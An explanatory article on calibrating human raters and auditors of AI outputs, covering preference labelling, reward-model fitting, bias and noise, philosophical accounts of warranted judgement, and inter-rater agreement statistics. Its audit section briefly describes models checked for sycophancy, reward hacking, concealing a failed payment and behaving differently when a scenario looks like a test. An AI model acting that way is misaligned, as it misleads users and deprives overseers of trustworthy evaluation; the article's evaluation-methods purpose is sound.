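# Calibrating human raters and auditors of AI behaviour: how to tell warranted judgements from bias

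## Who judges AI behaviour and what their judgements are used for

In human evaluation of AI, people judge what an AI system writes or does. Raters score, label or compare AI outputs, usually in large numbers and under written instructions. Auditors examine one system's behaviour in depth and report a verdict. Developers use raters' judgements to train and test models, and an auditor's verdict can help determine whether a system is fit to release or keep running.

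Each of these uses assumes that the judgement is warranted, meaning that it responds to a feature of the output that the agreed standard counts as relevant. Under a standard that covers accuracy but does not mention length, one rater might mark an answer down for a false claim and another might mark it down for being short. Only the first judgement is warranted, but both raters record a low score.

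### Four rating tasks

Comparison is the rating task that feeds training most directly. Suppose a user asks why a loaf of bread failed to rise. One response lists eight possible causes, while the other names old yeast and a cold kitchen and explains how to check for each. The rater picks the better response, and the record of that choice is called a preference label. Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on training from human feedback, that people are asked to choose because they find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Raters often mark their choice on a scale. A five-point version runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and some early projects used eight points, which rules out ties. Developers commonly keep only which response the rater preferred. The label is also purely relative, so a preferred answer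 about the loaf may still be wrong.

In rubric scoring, the rater judges one output at a time against a rubric, a written list of criteria and score levels. For example, a rubric for a model's summary of a lease might give 5 for no errors, 3 for an error that would not affect the tenant's decision and 1 for an error that would. Fortune (2026) describes a rubric-based benchmark from Mercor, a company that recruits specialists for AI developers. The benchmark tests models on work in medicine, management consulting, investment banking and law, and Mercor's contractors help to create both the tasks and the rubric. Developers can also turn rubric scores into preference labels by pairing the highest-scored response to a prompt with a lower-scored one, as Lambert notes.

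In safety labelling, raters assign a model's reply to a category under a written policy. If a model has explained which household cleaners give off toxic gas when mixed, for example, the rater must decide whether the reply is a safety warning or a harmful instruction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) treats this task separately from preference ranking because most of the public evidence of psychological strain among annotators comes from safety labelling and content moderation. Much less is known about strain in people who compare ordinary answers.

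An audit ends in a written verdict. An auditor might read forty long transcripts in which a model keeps the accounts of a fictional company, and conclude that it concealed a failed payment in three of them. The auditor has to decide where to look, what counts as concealment and how serious three cases in forty are. Language models now do some of this work. In *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), three of them scored every transcript from an automated audit for harmful compliance, sycophancy (flattering or over-agreeing with the user) and reward hacking (earning a task's score without doing the task as intended). They agreed moderately well on these behaviours but hardly at all on how realistic the test scenario was. Human auditors also have to judge realism, because a model may behave differently in a scenario that looks like a test.

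### Who the raters are in 2026

Raters range from crowd workers, who do short tasks on a web platform, to contractors on longer projects and specialists sought for their professional knowledge. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, citing Bloomberg, reports that experts make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British data-work platform. Recruiters offered up to $400 an hour to a civil rights attorney and up to $120 to a software engineer. Some contractors have no such expertise. Fortune mentions a 30-year-old with a background in news and social-media marketing who had spent about six months at Mercor transcribing videos and rating the quality of generated ones.

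Pay at the other end of the market is far lower. In a survey of 160 data workers in the United States, AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* found a median wage of $15 an hour. 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. Among workers whose tasks came with an estimated completion time, more than half felt the time was often too short to do the task accurately. The survey was small, was run by a union and an advocacy group, and covered data work more broadly than the rating of AI outputs. It recorded workers' views of their conditions and did not measure their errors. Better-paid workers can also face time pressure. bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a communications specialist whose client sharply cut the time for each task soon after she began, so that she risked losing pay for assignments that ran over.

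Ordinary users also rate outputs when they click a thumbs-up or choose between two replies. AI models now do some of the rating in place of people. Lambert writes that nobody outside the companies knows the balance of human and AI labels behind the latest models, and that as of 2026 no open model has been released with its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Outsiders can therefore seldom check whose judgements a given model reflects.

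### From a preference label to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way of using preference labels to shape model behaviour. As Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe it, developers first fine-tune a model on good example answers. They then train a second model, the reward model, on raters' preference labels to give any response a single numerical score. Finally, they train the first model to produce responses that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its fine-tuned version.

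The link between labels and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B. On the right, r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores for the two responses to the same prompt, and σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which converts any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5. It rises to 0.73 if A scores 1 point higher than B, and to 0.95 if A scores 3 points higher. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to both doesn't change it.

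To fit the formula, the developer starts with the labels and looks for the scores that would make them most probable. If raters chose A over B in 73 cases out of 100, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is about 1.

If two responses are equally good by the agreed standard but raters pick the longer one 60% of the time, the best-fitting reward gap is 0.41 in favour of length. Collecting ten times as many labels would make that estimate more precise but would not shrink the gap. In the last stage of training, longer answers then earn more reward, so the model's answers get longer. If half the raters favoured long answers and the other half favoured short ones equally strongly, the labels would split evenly and the gap would be zero. Random errors do less damage. If a tenth of labels flip by accident, a response that should win 80% of the time wins 74%, so the reward model still ranks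 it first but by a smaller margin.

Habits that raters share thus become habits of the model, while opposing habits tend to cancel out. Lambert lists several that can carry over: preferring long answers, certain formatting, flattery, and strong openings. Preferences for length and formatting are easier to detect and correct. A preference for flattery is harder because the labelling instructions often don't mention it.

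The shared habit may be temporary. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that fatigue or distress could shift what people reward. They treat each response's score as dependent on the rater's state, so the reward model fits an average over the states raters were in while labelling. The effect of those states fades as labels accumulate if they vary around a stable preference, but it persists if long shifts or upsetting material push most raters the same way for months, even when no rater influences another. The paper proposes a way to test this hypothesis but reports no data showing that such a shift has occurred.

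### Bias and noise

Bias is a departure from the standard in a predictable direction, while noise is scatter in judgements that should be the same. In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein illustrate the difference with teams at a shooting arcade. The biased team's shots all land off target in the same area, so an onlooker could predict where the next one will land, while the noisy team's shots land all over the place.

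The psychologist Daniel Kahneman told Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, that mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared. Bias here is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the errors, so noise squared is their variance. Suppose experts agree that the right score for an output is 5, and three raters give it 3, 4 and 5.

| | Score | Error (score − 5) | Squared error | Squared distance from the mean score, 4 |
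|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 3 | −2 | 4 | 1 |
| Rater 2 | 4 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rater 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mean | 4 | −1 | 1.67 | 0.67 |

The mean error is −1, so bias squared is 1. The noise variance is 0.67. Together they make 1.67, the mean squared error.

In the equation, a unit of squared bias adds as much error to a single judgement as a unit of noise variance. But averaging the ratings of nine independent raters with this same spread would reduce the noise variance to about 0.07 and leave the squared bias at 1. Developers who buy more labels therefore mostly reduce noise.

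Noise is also much easier to find than bias, because measuring it doesn't require knowing the right answer. An organisation can run what Kahneman calls a noise audit, in which interchangeable employees judge the same case independently and someone checks how much their judgements vary. When Kahneman's group did this at an insurance company, executives had expected premiums to vary by about 10%, but the figure was nearer 55%, according to Nesterak. Bias cannot be measured this way. Without the settled score of 5, the table above would show that three people disagree, but not whether they are harsh.

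*Precision in the Face of Noise* (Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes, 2024) defines for medical readers the three kinds of noise that Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein distinguish. Level noise is a stable difference between judges in how high or low they score overall. Pattern noise is a difference in how judges respond to particular cases. Occasion noise comes from passing influences such as tiredness or time pressure, and Wahid and colleagues count it as part of pattern noise. The variances of level and pattern noise add up to the total noise variance.

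Suppose the same three raters score another output 2, 3 and 1. On the first output, Rater 1 looked severe and Rater 3 generous, but their averages over the two outputs are much closer, at 2.5, 3.5 and 3. The variance of those averages, 0.17, is level noise. The total is 0.67, as before, so the remaining 0.50 is pattern noise, which arises because Rater 3 liked the first output more than the others did and the second one less. To learn whether that preference is stable or was specific to that day, someone would have to show Rater 3 the same outputs again on another day.

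The word "bias" causes some confusion here because psychologists also use it for a mental tendency, such as a preference for confident prose. Wahid and colleagues point out that such a tendency produces statistical bias when most judges share it and noise when it differs from judge to judge. The word "unwanted" also matters because, as Kahneman remarked in the interview, nobody wants all film reviewers to be identical. Some disagreement between raters of AI outputs may likewise reflect values that a developer should keep.

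### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how far repeated or independent ratings of the same output give the same result. In classical test theory, the traditional mathematical theory of test scores, it is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between the things scored. Validity is how far the ratings measure what they are meant to measure. Noise lowers reliability and so limits validity, because scores that vary mostly at random cannot closely match what they are meant to measure. A bias that all raters share does not lower reliability. If every rater docks one point for brevity, they will still agree with each other, but their scores for short outputs will be one point too low.

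Psychiatry faced this problem long before AI developers did. Clinicians disagreed on diagnoses, so the profession wrote explicit decision rules and structured interviews. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) reports that in field trials of the DSM-5, the American manual of mental disorders, agreement was between 0.20 and 0.39 for six diagnoses, a range labelled "questionable", and below 0.20 for three. On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The standing criticism is that reliability diverged from validity. People can apply diagnostic rules uniformly even if the rules don't pick out the right condition, and the same is true of a rubric.

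### Two senses of calibration

Rater calibration means getting raters to apply the same standard in the same way. Lambert uses the word in roughly this sense when he describes a typical six-week contract with a data vendor. The buyer and vendor spend the first weeks on calibration, narrowing down the goals and the method, and the buyer expects to throw out a larger share of the early batches than of later ones.

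Confidence calibration is the match between how sure a rater says they are and how often they are right. A rater who reports 80% confidence on fifty labels should be right on about forty of them.

A rater's accuracy and calibration can differ. A rater who matches the settled answers only 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence applies the standard poorly but knows it, while one who matches them 95% of the time and reports 70% confidence applies it well but underrates themselves. This matters for any team that sends doubtful cases to a second rater, because a rater who is sure and wrong will never flag the case.

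## What separates a warranted judgement from a biased one

A rater's confidence doesn't show whether a judgement is warranted, since a biased rater may feel as sure as a careful one. The philosophers David Hume and John Rawls described the qualities of a good judge and the conditions a good judge needs, and Thomas Kelly has tried to say what bias is. Their work supports testing instead whether a reaction responds to the right features.

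### Hume's good critic

In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), Hume argues that some people are better placed to judge art than others. Feelings about art don't seem to be the sort of thing that can be mistaken, yet nobody takes seriously a reader who ranks the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton. Hume explains why some judges are better with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a cask. One says it is good apart from a slight taste of leather, and the other says the same but tastes iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

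Hume adds that the men's palates would have been just as sensitive if nobody had emptied the cask, though it would have been harder to convince the bystanders. Likewise, a rater can be right about a fault in an AI output even if there is no reference item to prove it. A reference item is an output whose correct rating experts have already settled.

The good critic in Hume's essay has five qualities. Delicacy is the ability to notice small ingredients in a mixture. Practice and comparison with other works sharpen it. Good sense lets the critic see how the parts of a work serve its purpose, and freedom from prejudice means considering only the work, whatever one feels about its author. The joint verdict of such critics is the standard of taste. But Hume also says a critic should judge a speech from the position of its intended audience. Similarly, a rater judging an explanation for a ten-year-old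 shouldn't mark it down for leaving out the equations.

Hume considers some differences in taste blameless. A reader may love Ovid at twenty and Tacitus at fifty, and one person may prefer concise writing while another prefers a fuller style. A critic errs by condemning every style but one. In training data, though, even a blameless preference can do harm if most raters share it, because the reward model then learns it too.

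### Rawls's competent judge

Rawls (1951), in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, wanted a reasonable method for deciding between people's competing interests, and proposed starting from the judgements of competent people. He defined a competent judge as someone of at least normal intelligence who knows the facts of the case, weighs reasons on both sides, is willing to reconsider, and tries to allow for their own emotional and moral leanings. A competent judge can also imagine each of the interests at stake as if it were their own.

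Even a competent person judges badly in bad conditions, so Rawls relies only on what he calls considered judgements. The judge must have nothing to fear or gain from the verdict, and must have looked carefully into the facts and given everyone concerned a fair hearing. The case must involve a real conflict of interests. The judge must feel certain, and other competent judges must have reached the same verdict on similar cases. The judgement must also be intuitive, meaning that the judge didn't reach it by deliberately applying an ethical principle.

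Many rating jobs would fail to meet some of these conditions. A contractor who loses work when her scores differ from the majority's has a reason to guess what the majority will say. One who has ninety seconds to rate a two-page answer can't look carefully into the facts. Each circumstance is a reason to trust a rating less, though neither proves that a particular rating is wrong.

### Kelly's account of bias

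The word "bias" comes from lawn bowls. Kelly's *Bias* (2022) explains that makers weighted one side of each ball so that it would curve as it rolled, and that most modern uses keep the idea of a pull in a particular direction. The book develops this idea into what Kelly calls the norm-theoretic account, which holds that bias typically involves "a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness" (quoted in Kishore's 2024 review). The norm must be genuine, not a mere convention or statistical average. Kishore gives the example of an Uber driver who accepts bookings from everyone except Black women. He breaks a genuine moral norm against discrimination, and the pattern of his refusals makes the departure systematic.

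The account has well-known counterexamples. People who always mispronounce a word depart systematically from a standard, but few would call them biased. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *Bias* adds a basketball referee who penalises the attacking player even when the defender moves sideways into his path. He makes this mistake equally often for both teams, so he seems incompetent rather than biased. Kelly replies that he is making a loose everyday concept more precise for theoretical use and never meant to capture every use of the word. He also suggests that typical cases of bias break a norm of symmetry, the requirement to treat like cases alike. The referee follows that norm in how he treats the two teams.

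Other philosophers doubt that bias is always a fault. Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, describes a functional account on which a bias is whatever steers a person or machine to one conclusion when the evidence fits several. For example, people can see depth in a shaded picture because their visual system treats light as coming from above, which it usually does. Antony (2022) likewise argues that biases of feeling make close relationships possible. Berker (2025), however, doubts in *Comments on Kelly* that "bias" has any neutral sense. In his reply, *In Defense of Bias*, Kelly argues that many typical cases of bias don't involve choosing between conclusions that fit the evidence equally well.

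For ratings, much of this disagreement is about what the word "bias" means. Johnson accepts that the functional account needs a further theory to separate harmful biases from useful ones, and comparing ratings with a standard is one way to supply it.

### The relevance test

These ideas lead to a test of warrant. The argument for it has four steps.

1. A judgement is warranted so far as it responds to features that the agreed standard counts.
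2. If a judgement responds to a feature, then a large enough change in that feature alone would change the judgement.
3. A warranted judgement should therefore change when a feature that the standard counts changes enough to alter the correct rating.
4. If a judgement changes while all those features stay the same, something else is influencing it, and to that extent it is unwarranted.

The test depends on what the rater would have done in other circumstances, because a single verdict reveals very little. Public Discourse (2023), discussing Kelly's book, points out that a biased process can have an unbiased outcome. A survey that samples only one city will give the right result if that city happens to resemble the whole United States. Similarly, a rater who always picks the longer answer will be right whenever the longer answer is better. To tell this rater from a careful one, someone has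 to check which answer the rater picks when the shorter one is better.

Suppose a standard for factual answers counts only accuracy. A researcher writes a correct and a wrong answer to the same question, each in a short and a long version, and four raters score them from 1 to 5.

| | Correct, short | Correct, long | Wrong, short | Wrong, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
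| Carla | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Dev | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Asha's scores depend on accuracy and not on length, as the standard requires. Ben's do the reverse. Carla gives three extra points for accuracy and one for length, so her judgements are largely warranted but biased towards long answers. Dev doesn't favour long answers, but he doesn't notice errors either. He is like the basketball referee, who treats both teams alike but ignores the defender's movement, which the rules require him to consider. Both men's judgements are unwarranted, whether or not they count as biased.

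A single shift in a score may be noise, so the researcher needs to see it recur across repeated ratings before calling it bias. Changing one feature alone can also be hard, because lengthening an answer often adds information or makes it vaguer, and researchers have to design their experiments to account for this.

### Strong feeling, speed and missing reasons

The test does not depend on how strongly a rater feels, how quickly they decide or how well they can explain themselves. Rawls likewise considered it irrelevant to his method whether emotional attitudes had caused a considered judgement. He also noted that a considered judgement states a preference between interests in view of the facts, without giving reasons.

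The dispute over disgust shows why a strong reaction is hard to interpret. In *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1997), the American bioethicist Leon Kass argued against human cloning and defended disgust as a guide. He conceded that revulsion is not an argument and that people now calmly accept some things that once repelled them. But he held that in crucial cases repugnance expresses wisdom that people can't fully articulate through reason. He observed that hardly anyone could give an argument equal to the horror of father–daughter incest, yet few people conclude that the horror is a prejudice.

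The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, in *Hiding from Humanity* (2004), argued that disgust is a poor basis for law. She traced it to ideas of contamination and to people's discomfort with their own animal bodies, and described how societies have directed it at Jews, women and gay men. Indignation is different in her view because it involves a claim that someone has done harm, and other people can examine that claim.

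Nussbaum's history is good evidence that disgust often responds to the wrong features, so disgust alone should carry little weight. But it doesn't show that every disgusted reaction is a prejudice. The relevance test is to identify what would make the disgust go away. A man who is disgusted by two men kissing, but not by a man and a woman kissing in the same way, is reacting to the sex of the people involved, which is irrelevant under a standard of equal treatment. If a chatbot's joke about a child's death disgusts a rater but an equally crude joke about a broken umbrella doesn't, she may well be responding to cruelty. The test can't settle the argument about cloning because the two sides disagree about which features of cloning matter morally.

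Jonathan Haidt concluded that moral judgement usually starts from a quick intuition and that people look for reasons afterwards. In *Moral Dumbfounding* (2000), he, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy told students about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who have sex once, use two kinds of contraception and keep it secret. Many students condemned the act and mentioned dangers that the story ruled out, such as inbreeding. When the interviewer pointed this out, they often gave up that reason but still condemned the act.

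Critics think the students had better reasons than they managed to defend. Daniel Jacobson argued in 2012 that an act can be wrong because it is reckless, even if it causes no harm. Drunk driving, for example, is wrong even when the driver gets home safely. Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman (2015), in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark*, found that participants tended not to believe that the siblings' act was harmless, even though it was harmless in the story. Cillian McHugh and colleagues (2020), in *Reasons or Rationalizations*, replied that endorsing a reason doesn't prove that one's judgement rests on it. They checked whether participants stated the harm-based reason themselves and applied it consistently in other situations. Few did both, and some participants still appeared dumbfounded.

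If Jacobson and Royzman are right, people can have a good reason for a judgement and still lose an argument about it. Haidt and McHugh's view implies that a fluent explanation may have little to do with what produced the judgement. On either view, it would be a mistake to treat a rater's silence as proof of prejudice or an eloquent rationale as proof that the judgement is warranted. How well raters can identify what influenced them is a separate, empirical question.

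Quick judgements, too, can be warranted or biased. A fluent reader sees a grammatical mistake at once, and a practised nurse may spot a dangerous dose as quickly. But Hume warned that a hurry of thought on first reading can hide a work's real qualities, and that showy writing pleases at first and then loses its appeal. A quick reaction therefore deserves more trust if it survives a second reading.

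### Four hard cases

A rater might find a reply "creepy" without being able to name a rule it breaks. Suppose a user tells a companion chatbot that she has had a bad week, and the chatbot answers warmly, remembers her sister's name and adds that she can always talk to it instead of her friends. Someone could show the rater the same reply without the remark about her friends. If it no longer seems creepy, the rater was probably reacting to the attempt to draw the user away from them, which a policy on manipulation would count as a fault. If the feeling goes away only when the rater believes that a person wrote the same words, it depends on authorship. Until someone has tried such changes, it is sensible to record the reaction without explaining it, since it may point to a fault that the policy's writers hadn't thought of.

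The value of an apology can depend on who makes it. An airline passenger might rate an apology for a cancelled flight highly, then lower the rating after learning that an AI system wrote it. If the standard covers only the wording, such as whether the message admits the mistake and explains how to get a refund, the drop is a bias, because the wording hasn't changed. But people also value apologies as signs of remorse and as promises to do better. If the standard covers those, it matters whether the author can feel remorse or make a promise on the airline's behalf. Developers should ask raters about wording and sincerity separately, because blinding (hiding the author's identity) would remove a source of bias from the rating of the wording but withhold relevant information from the rating of sincerity.

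Confident answers raise a different difficulty, because confidence can be relevant and misleading at the same time. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time about when bridges opened. One version of its answer gives the year flatly, as if it were 95% certain, and another says "probably", which readers take to mean 60%. A standard that counts honest uncertainty might use the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. The average for each version is:

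Confident: 0.6 × (1 − 0.95)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.95)² ≈ 0.36

Hedged: 0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.24

The hedged version is better. But if the model were right 95% of the time, the confident version would be better, scoring about 0.05 against 0.17 for the hedged one. Which version a rater should prefer therefore depends on the model's record, which a rater looking at one answer usually can't see. A rater who prefers the confident version in both situations is responding to its tone rather than to whether the model's record justifies that confidence.

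Most raters may be wrong about a coded slur. Suppose ten raters read a joke containing a word that most people take for a harmless nickname. Only the two raters who belong to the group the word insults mark the joke as abusive. When an ordinary nickname replaces the word, only those two change their ratings. If the policy counts slurs as abuse, the other eight have missed a relevant feature, much like the people who laughed at the wine tasters. Rawls wanted a competent judge to have direct experience of the interests at stake, and such experience helps to explain why the two noticed the slur.

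Belonging to the group doesn't automatically make the two raters right, since anyone can read an insult into an innocent word. Records of how people use the word would provide independent evidence, as the key in the cask did. If those records showed that the word was a slur, a developer who discarded the two ratings as outliers would be removing the only warranted ones. If all the raters understand the word but differ over how much offence is acceptable in a joke, they may be disagreeing about values instead.

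### Objections to the test

Raters can pass the relevance test and still treat people unfairly, because the test doesn't check whether the standard itself is fair. Johnson imagines a Dr R, who judges applicants for a mathematics programme by standardised test scores alone and deliberately avoids learning their gender. Johnson argues that this method can still be biased against women if they score lower because they have had less access to test preparation. A rubric that rewards "professional English" might be biased against answers in Nigerian English, however carefully raters applied it. Even Hume, who demanded freedom from prejudice, dismissed the Koran in the same essay as a "wild and absurd performance" and assumed that crude paintings would fill "a peasant or Indian" with admiration.

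A standard should itself be examined, and its purpose is a good place to start. Rawls held that the relevant characteristics for distributing a good are the needs and wants it can satisfy. Hunger is relevant to a claim on food, but the length of the claimant's surname isn't. If an answer is supposed to help a customer in Lagos claim a refund, its dialect matters only as far as it affects whether the customer can understand it. Rawls also let principles and judgements correct each other. He described people who blame someone for traits that person couldn't have chosen, then withdraw the blame when they see that it conflicts with a principle they accept. Judgements can also correct principles, so if careful raters keep objecting to the scores a rubric requires, the developer should re-examine the rubric.

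Accepting this reply means conceding that a rating can be warranted under the rubric and still biased under the norm of fairness. Kelly judges bias by genuine norms, whereas a rubric is a convention that some organisation has adopted.

People also dispute which features are relevant. Johnson notes that, on Kelly's account, someone who accuses another person of bias relies on their own view of the correct norm, so two people can sincerely accuse each other. Psychologists have had this argument about their own experiments. Seppälä (2022) recounts Joseph Cesario's objection that participants who act on stereotypes may not be making an "error" from a Bayesian perspective, which asks how a person should use prior information under uncertainty. Seppälä answers that researchers may have an ethical reason to call such decisions erroneous, because they reflect illegal and morally condemnable discrimination.

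An experiment can't resolve that dispute, but it can narrow it by measuring whether a rater's score falls when the author's name changes. People with opposing standards can accept the same result and argue only about whether the name should count. In the apology case, a developer could report the effect of AI authorship and let readers apply the standard they think right.

The charge of circularity is harder to answer, because if the same experts write the rubric and settle the correct ratings, raters who match those ratings may simply have learned the experts' habits. Rawls saw this danger in his own method. He wanted to use competent judges' judgements as evidence for principles, so he refused to define those judges by the principles they accepted. He also required considered judgements to be intuitive, since a judgement that someone reached by applying a principle can't be an independent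 test of it. Hume thought the question of who has good sense and is free from prejudice was one of fact, which people can argue about with evidence.

Developers can adopt both precautions by choosing experts for knowledge and experience that others can check, and by asking some of them to judge outputs before they see the rubric. They can also use outside facts where they exist, such as a court record for a legal citation or the result of running code. A reference item that experts settled by applying the rubric shows only whether raters apply that rubric in the same way.

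There may be no outside fact against which to check judgements of qualities such as tact. R. M. Hare and Peter Singer criticised Rawls's method as subjectivist because it rests on people's judgements. O'Neil replied in *On Rawls' Justification Procedure* that objectivity requires only a rational procedure for justifying principles, and that some appeal to consensus is inescapable. That defence works only if the people who agree judged independently, so agreement among experts who trained together and wrote the rubric together is much weaker support than it seems.

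## How far raters agree, and what agreement shows

Testing whether raters agree is much easier than testing whether they respond to the right features. Published evaluations usually report one or two of several agreement statistics, which can give very different impressions of the same ratings.

### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement is the share of outputs that two raters labelled the same way. It works for any set of categories, but it includes agreement by chance. Two raters who label outputs "harmful" or "safe" by tossing coins will agree on about half of them.

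Cohen's kappa allows for luck. It suits two raters who sort the same outputs into unordered categories:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the proportion of outputs on which the raters agreed, and p_e is the proportion on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and negative for less agreement than chance would produce. The DSM-5 field trials used this scale. Fleiss' kappa extends kappa to more than two raters, and weighted kappa treats a disagreement as smaller when the labels are closer together on an ordered scale.

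Suppose Ines and Tom label two sets of 100 outputs.

| | Both say "harmful" | Both say "safe" | Only Ines says "harmful" | Only Tom says "harmful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Set 2 | 2 | 78 | 10 | 10 |

They agree on 80 outputs in each set. In Set 1, each rater calls 50 outputs harmful, so:

p_e = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50

κ = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60

In Set 2, each rater calls only 12 outputs harmful:

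p_e = 0.12 × 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.88 = 0.7888

κ = (0.80 − 0.7888) / (1 − 0.7888) = 0.05

If two raters each label 88% of outputs "safe" at random, they will agree on about 79 outputs in 100, so agreeing on 80 is barely more than chance. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, so when one label is very common, it can be close to zero even though the raters agree on most outputs. Statisticians call this the prevalence problem.

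Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, can be low even when raters mostly agree. This happens often in evaluations of AI systems because most outputs are acceptable. In *Evaluating Scaffolding-Oriented Multi-Agent Large Language Model System for Clinical Interview Training* (2026), experts checked an AI system that played a patient for trainee clinicians. They judged that it revealed information at a suitable pace in about 99% of its messages, yet kappa was only 0.31. Agreement beyond chance was near zero on whether the system kept to its script, although almost every reply passed.

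*PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of how AI assistants use what they remember about a user, contains the extreme case. Two annotators judged whether 400 stated preferences were still valid, and both said yes every time. Their agreement was 100%, but kappa is undefined because its formula divides zero by zero. When the same annotators judged whether a preference applied to a situation, they agreed 99.25% of the time and kappa was 0.985, which implies that they used both answers about equally often.

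### What Gwet's AC1 changes

Some researchers regard the low kappa in cases like Set 2 as an artefact and calculate chance agreement differently. Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa, but for two labels it uses:

p_e = 2π(1 − π)

where π is the average share of outputs that the raters called harmful. This quantity is 0.5 when the labels are equally common and shrinks towards zero as one of them takes over. The reasoning is that raters guess only on some outputs, and that they are probably not guessing much if nearly all their labels are the same. AC1 is 0.60 for Set 1, exactly like kappa. For Set 2, p_e is 0.21 and AC1 is 0.75.

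*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) reports AC1 beside kappa because most of its labels were "appropriate". When there are two labels, another adjusted statistic, PABAK, is twice the proportion of agreement minus one, so it gives 0.60 for both of Ines and Tom's sets. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports PABAK, kappa and percent agreement for three experts who annotated 25 records of AI systems doing research. The experts agreed 92.6% of the time.

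A higher agreement statistic isn't necessarily more accurate. Between them, the two raters flagged 22 outputs in Set 2 as harmful, but both flagged only 2 of these. Random labelling at the same rates would have produced 1.4 joint flags on average, so the raters have shown almost no shared ability to find harmful outputs. If the developer needs them to do that, the kappa of 0.05 is a better warning than the AC1 of 0.75. If the developer only wants to know how often a different rater would have changed the label, percent agreement is enough to show that this happens one time in five. Publishing the four counts would let readers calculate whichever figure they need.

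### Krippendorff's alpha and the intraclass correlation

Krippendorff's alpha suits data that kappa can't easily handle, such as a crowdsourced project in which forty raters each see a different part of the material. It copes with any number of raters and with missing ratings:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between ratings of the same output. D_e is the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole set, whichever outputs they belong to. The researcher chooses how to measure disagreement. With unordered categories, every mismatch counts as 1. With numerical scores, the usual measure is the squared difference, so a 1 against a 5 counts sixteen times as much as a 1 against a 2. The prevalence problem remains, with alpha at 0.60 for Set 1 and 0.06 for Set 2.

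The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) estimates reliability, in the sense of classical test theory, for numerical scores such as rubric scores from 1 to 5. A common version, ICC(2,1), is:

ICC(2,1) = V_outputs / (V_outputs + V_raters + V_residual)

V_outputs is the variance from real differences between the outputs, V_raters is level noise, and V_residual is the remaining variance. A related version, ICC(3,1), leaves out V_raters. If Tom always scores outputs one point lower than Ines does, ICC(3,1) is 1 but ICC(2,1) is lower.

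These versions describe a single rater. If a developer averages k raters, the last two variances shrink by a factor of k, and the reliability of the average is:

ICC(2,k) = k × ICC(2,1) / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC(2,1))

Scores averaged across raters can be much more reliable than a single rater's. In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026), five experts scored medical answers from AI models and doctors. The reliability of their averaged scores, ICC(2,k), ranged from 0.748 for instructions on taking the medicine to 0.940 for Western diagnosis. Converting these to the reliability of a single expert gives about 0.37 and 0.76. A developer who relied on the 0.748 figure and then hired one expert to score instructions would get far noisier ratings than expected.

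The ICC also depends on how much the outputs differ in quality. Suppose V_raters and V_residual add up to 0.5. If the outputs range from dreadful to excellent, with a variance of 1.5, the ICC is 0.75. If the same raters score outputs of similar quality, with a variance of 0.1, the ICC is 0.17. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), two language models scored messages from group discussions. On some dimensions the two models mostly agreed on the exact score, but the ICC was low because most messages received the same score.

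### Why fixed cut-offs mislead

Many papers translate these statistics into words such as "moderate" or "excellent", but the scales conflict. A kappa of 0.35 is "fair" on the best-known scale, which Landis and Koch published in 1977, but "poor" on Fleiss's. An ICC of 0.45 is "fair" according to Cicchetti but "poor" according to Koo and Li. Landis and Koch based their boundaries on personal opinion and offered no evidence for them.

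*Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) describes a kappa of at least 0.60 as an industry standard for strong agreement. But kappa varies with the number of categories as well as with prevalence. Bakeman and colleagues calculated that two observers who are each right 85% of the time would have a kappa of 0.49 with two equally common categories, 0.60 with three and 0.69 with ten. Equally accurate raters could therefore miss the standard when they choose between safe and harmful but meet it when they choose from a longer list of policy categories.

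Kappa also depends on how common harmful outputs are. If two raters each label 90% of harmful outputs and 90% of safe ones correctly, and make their mistakes independently, kappa is 0.64 when half the outputs are harmful and 0.25 when 5% are. The raters are equally skilled in both cases, but their "harmful" labels are less trustworthy in the second because about two-thirds of them are on safe outputs.

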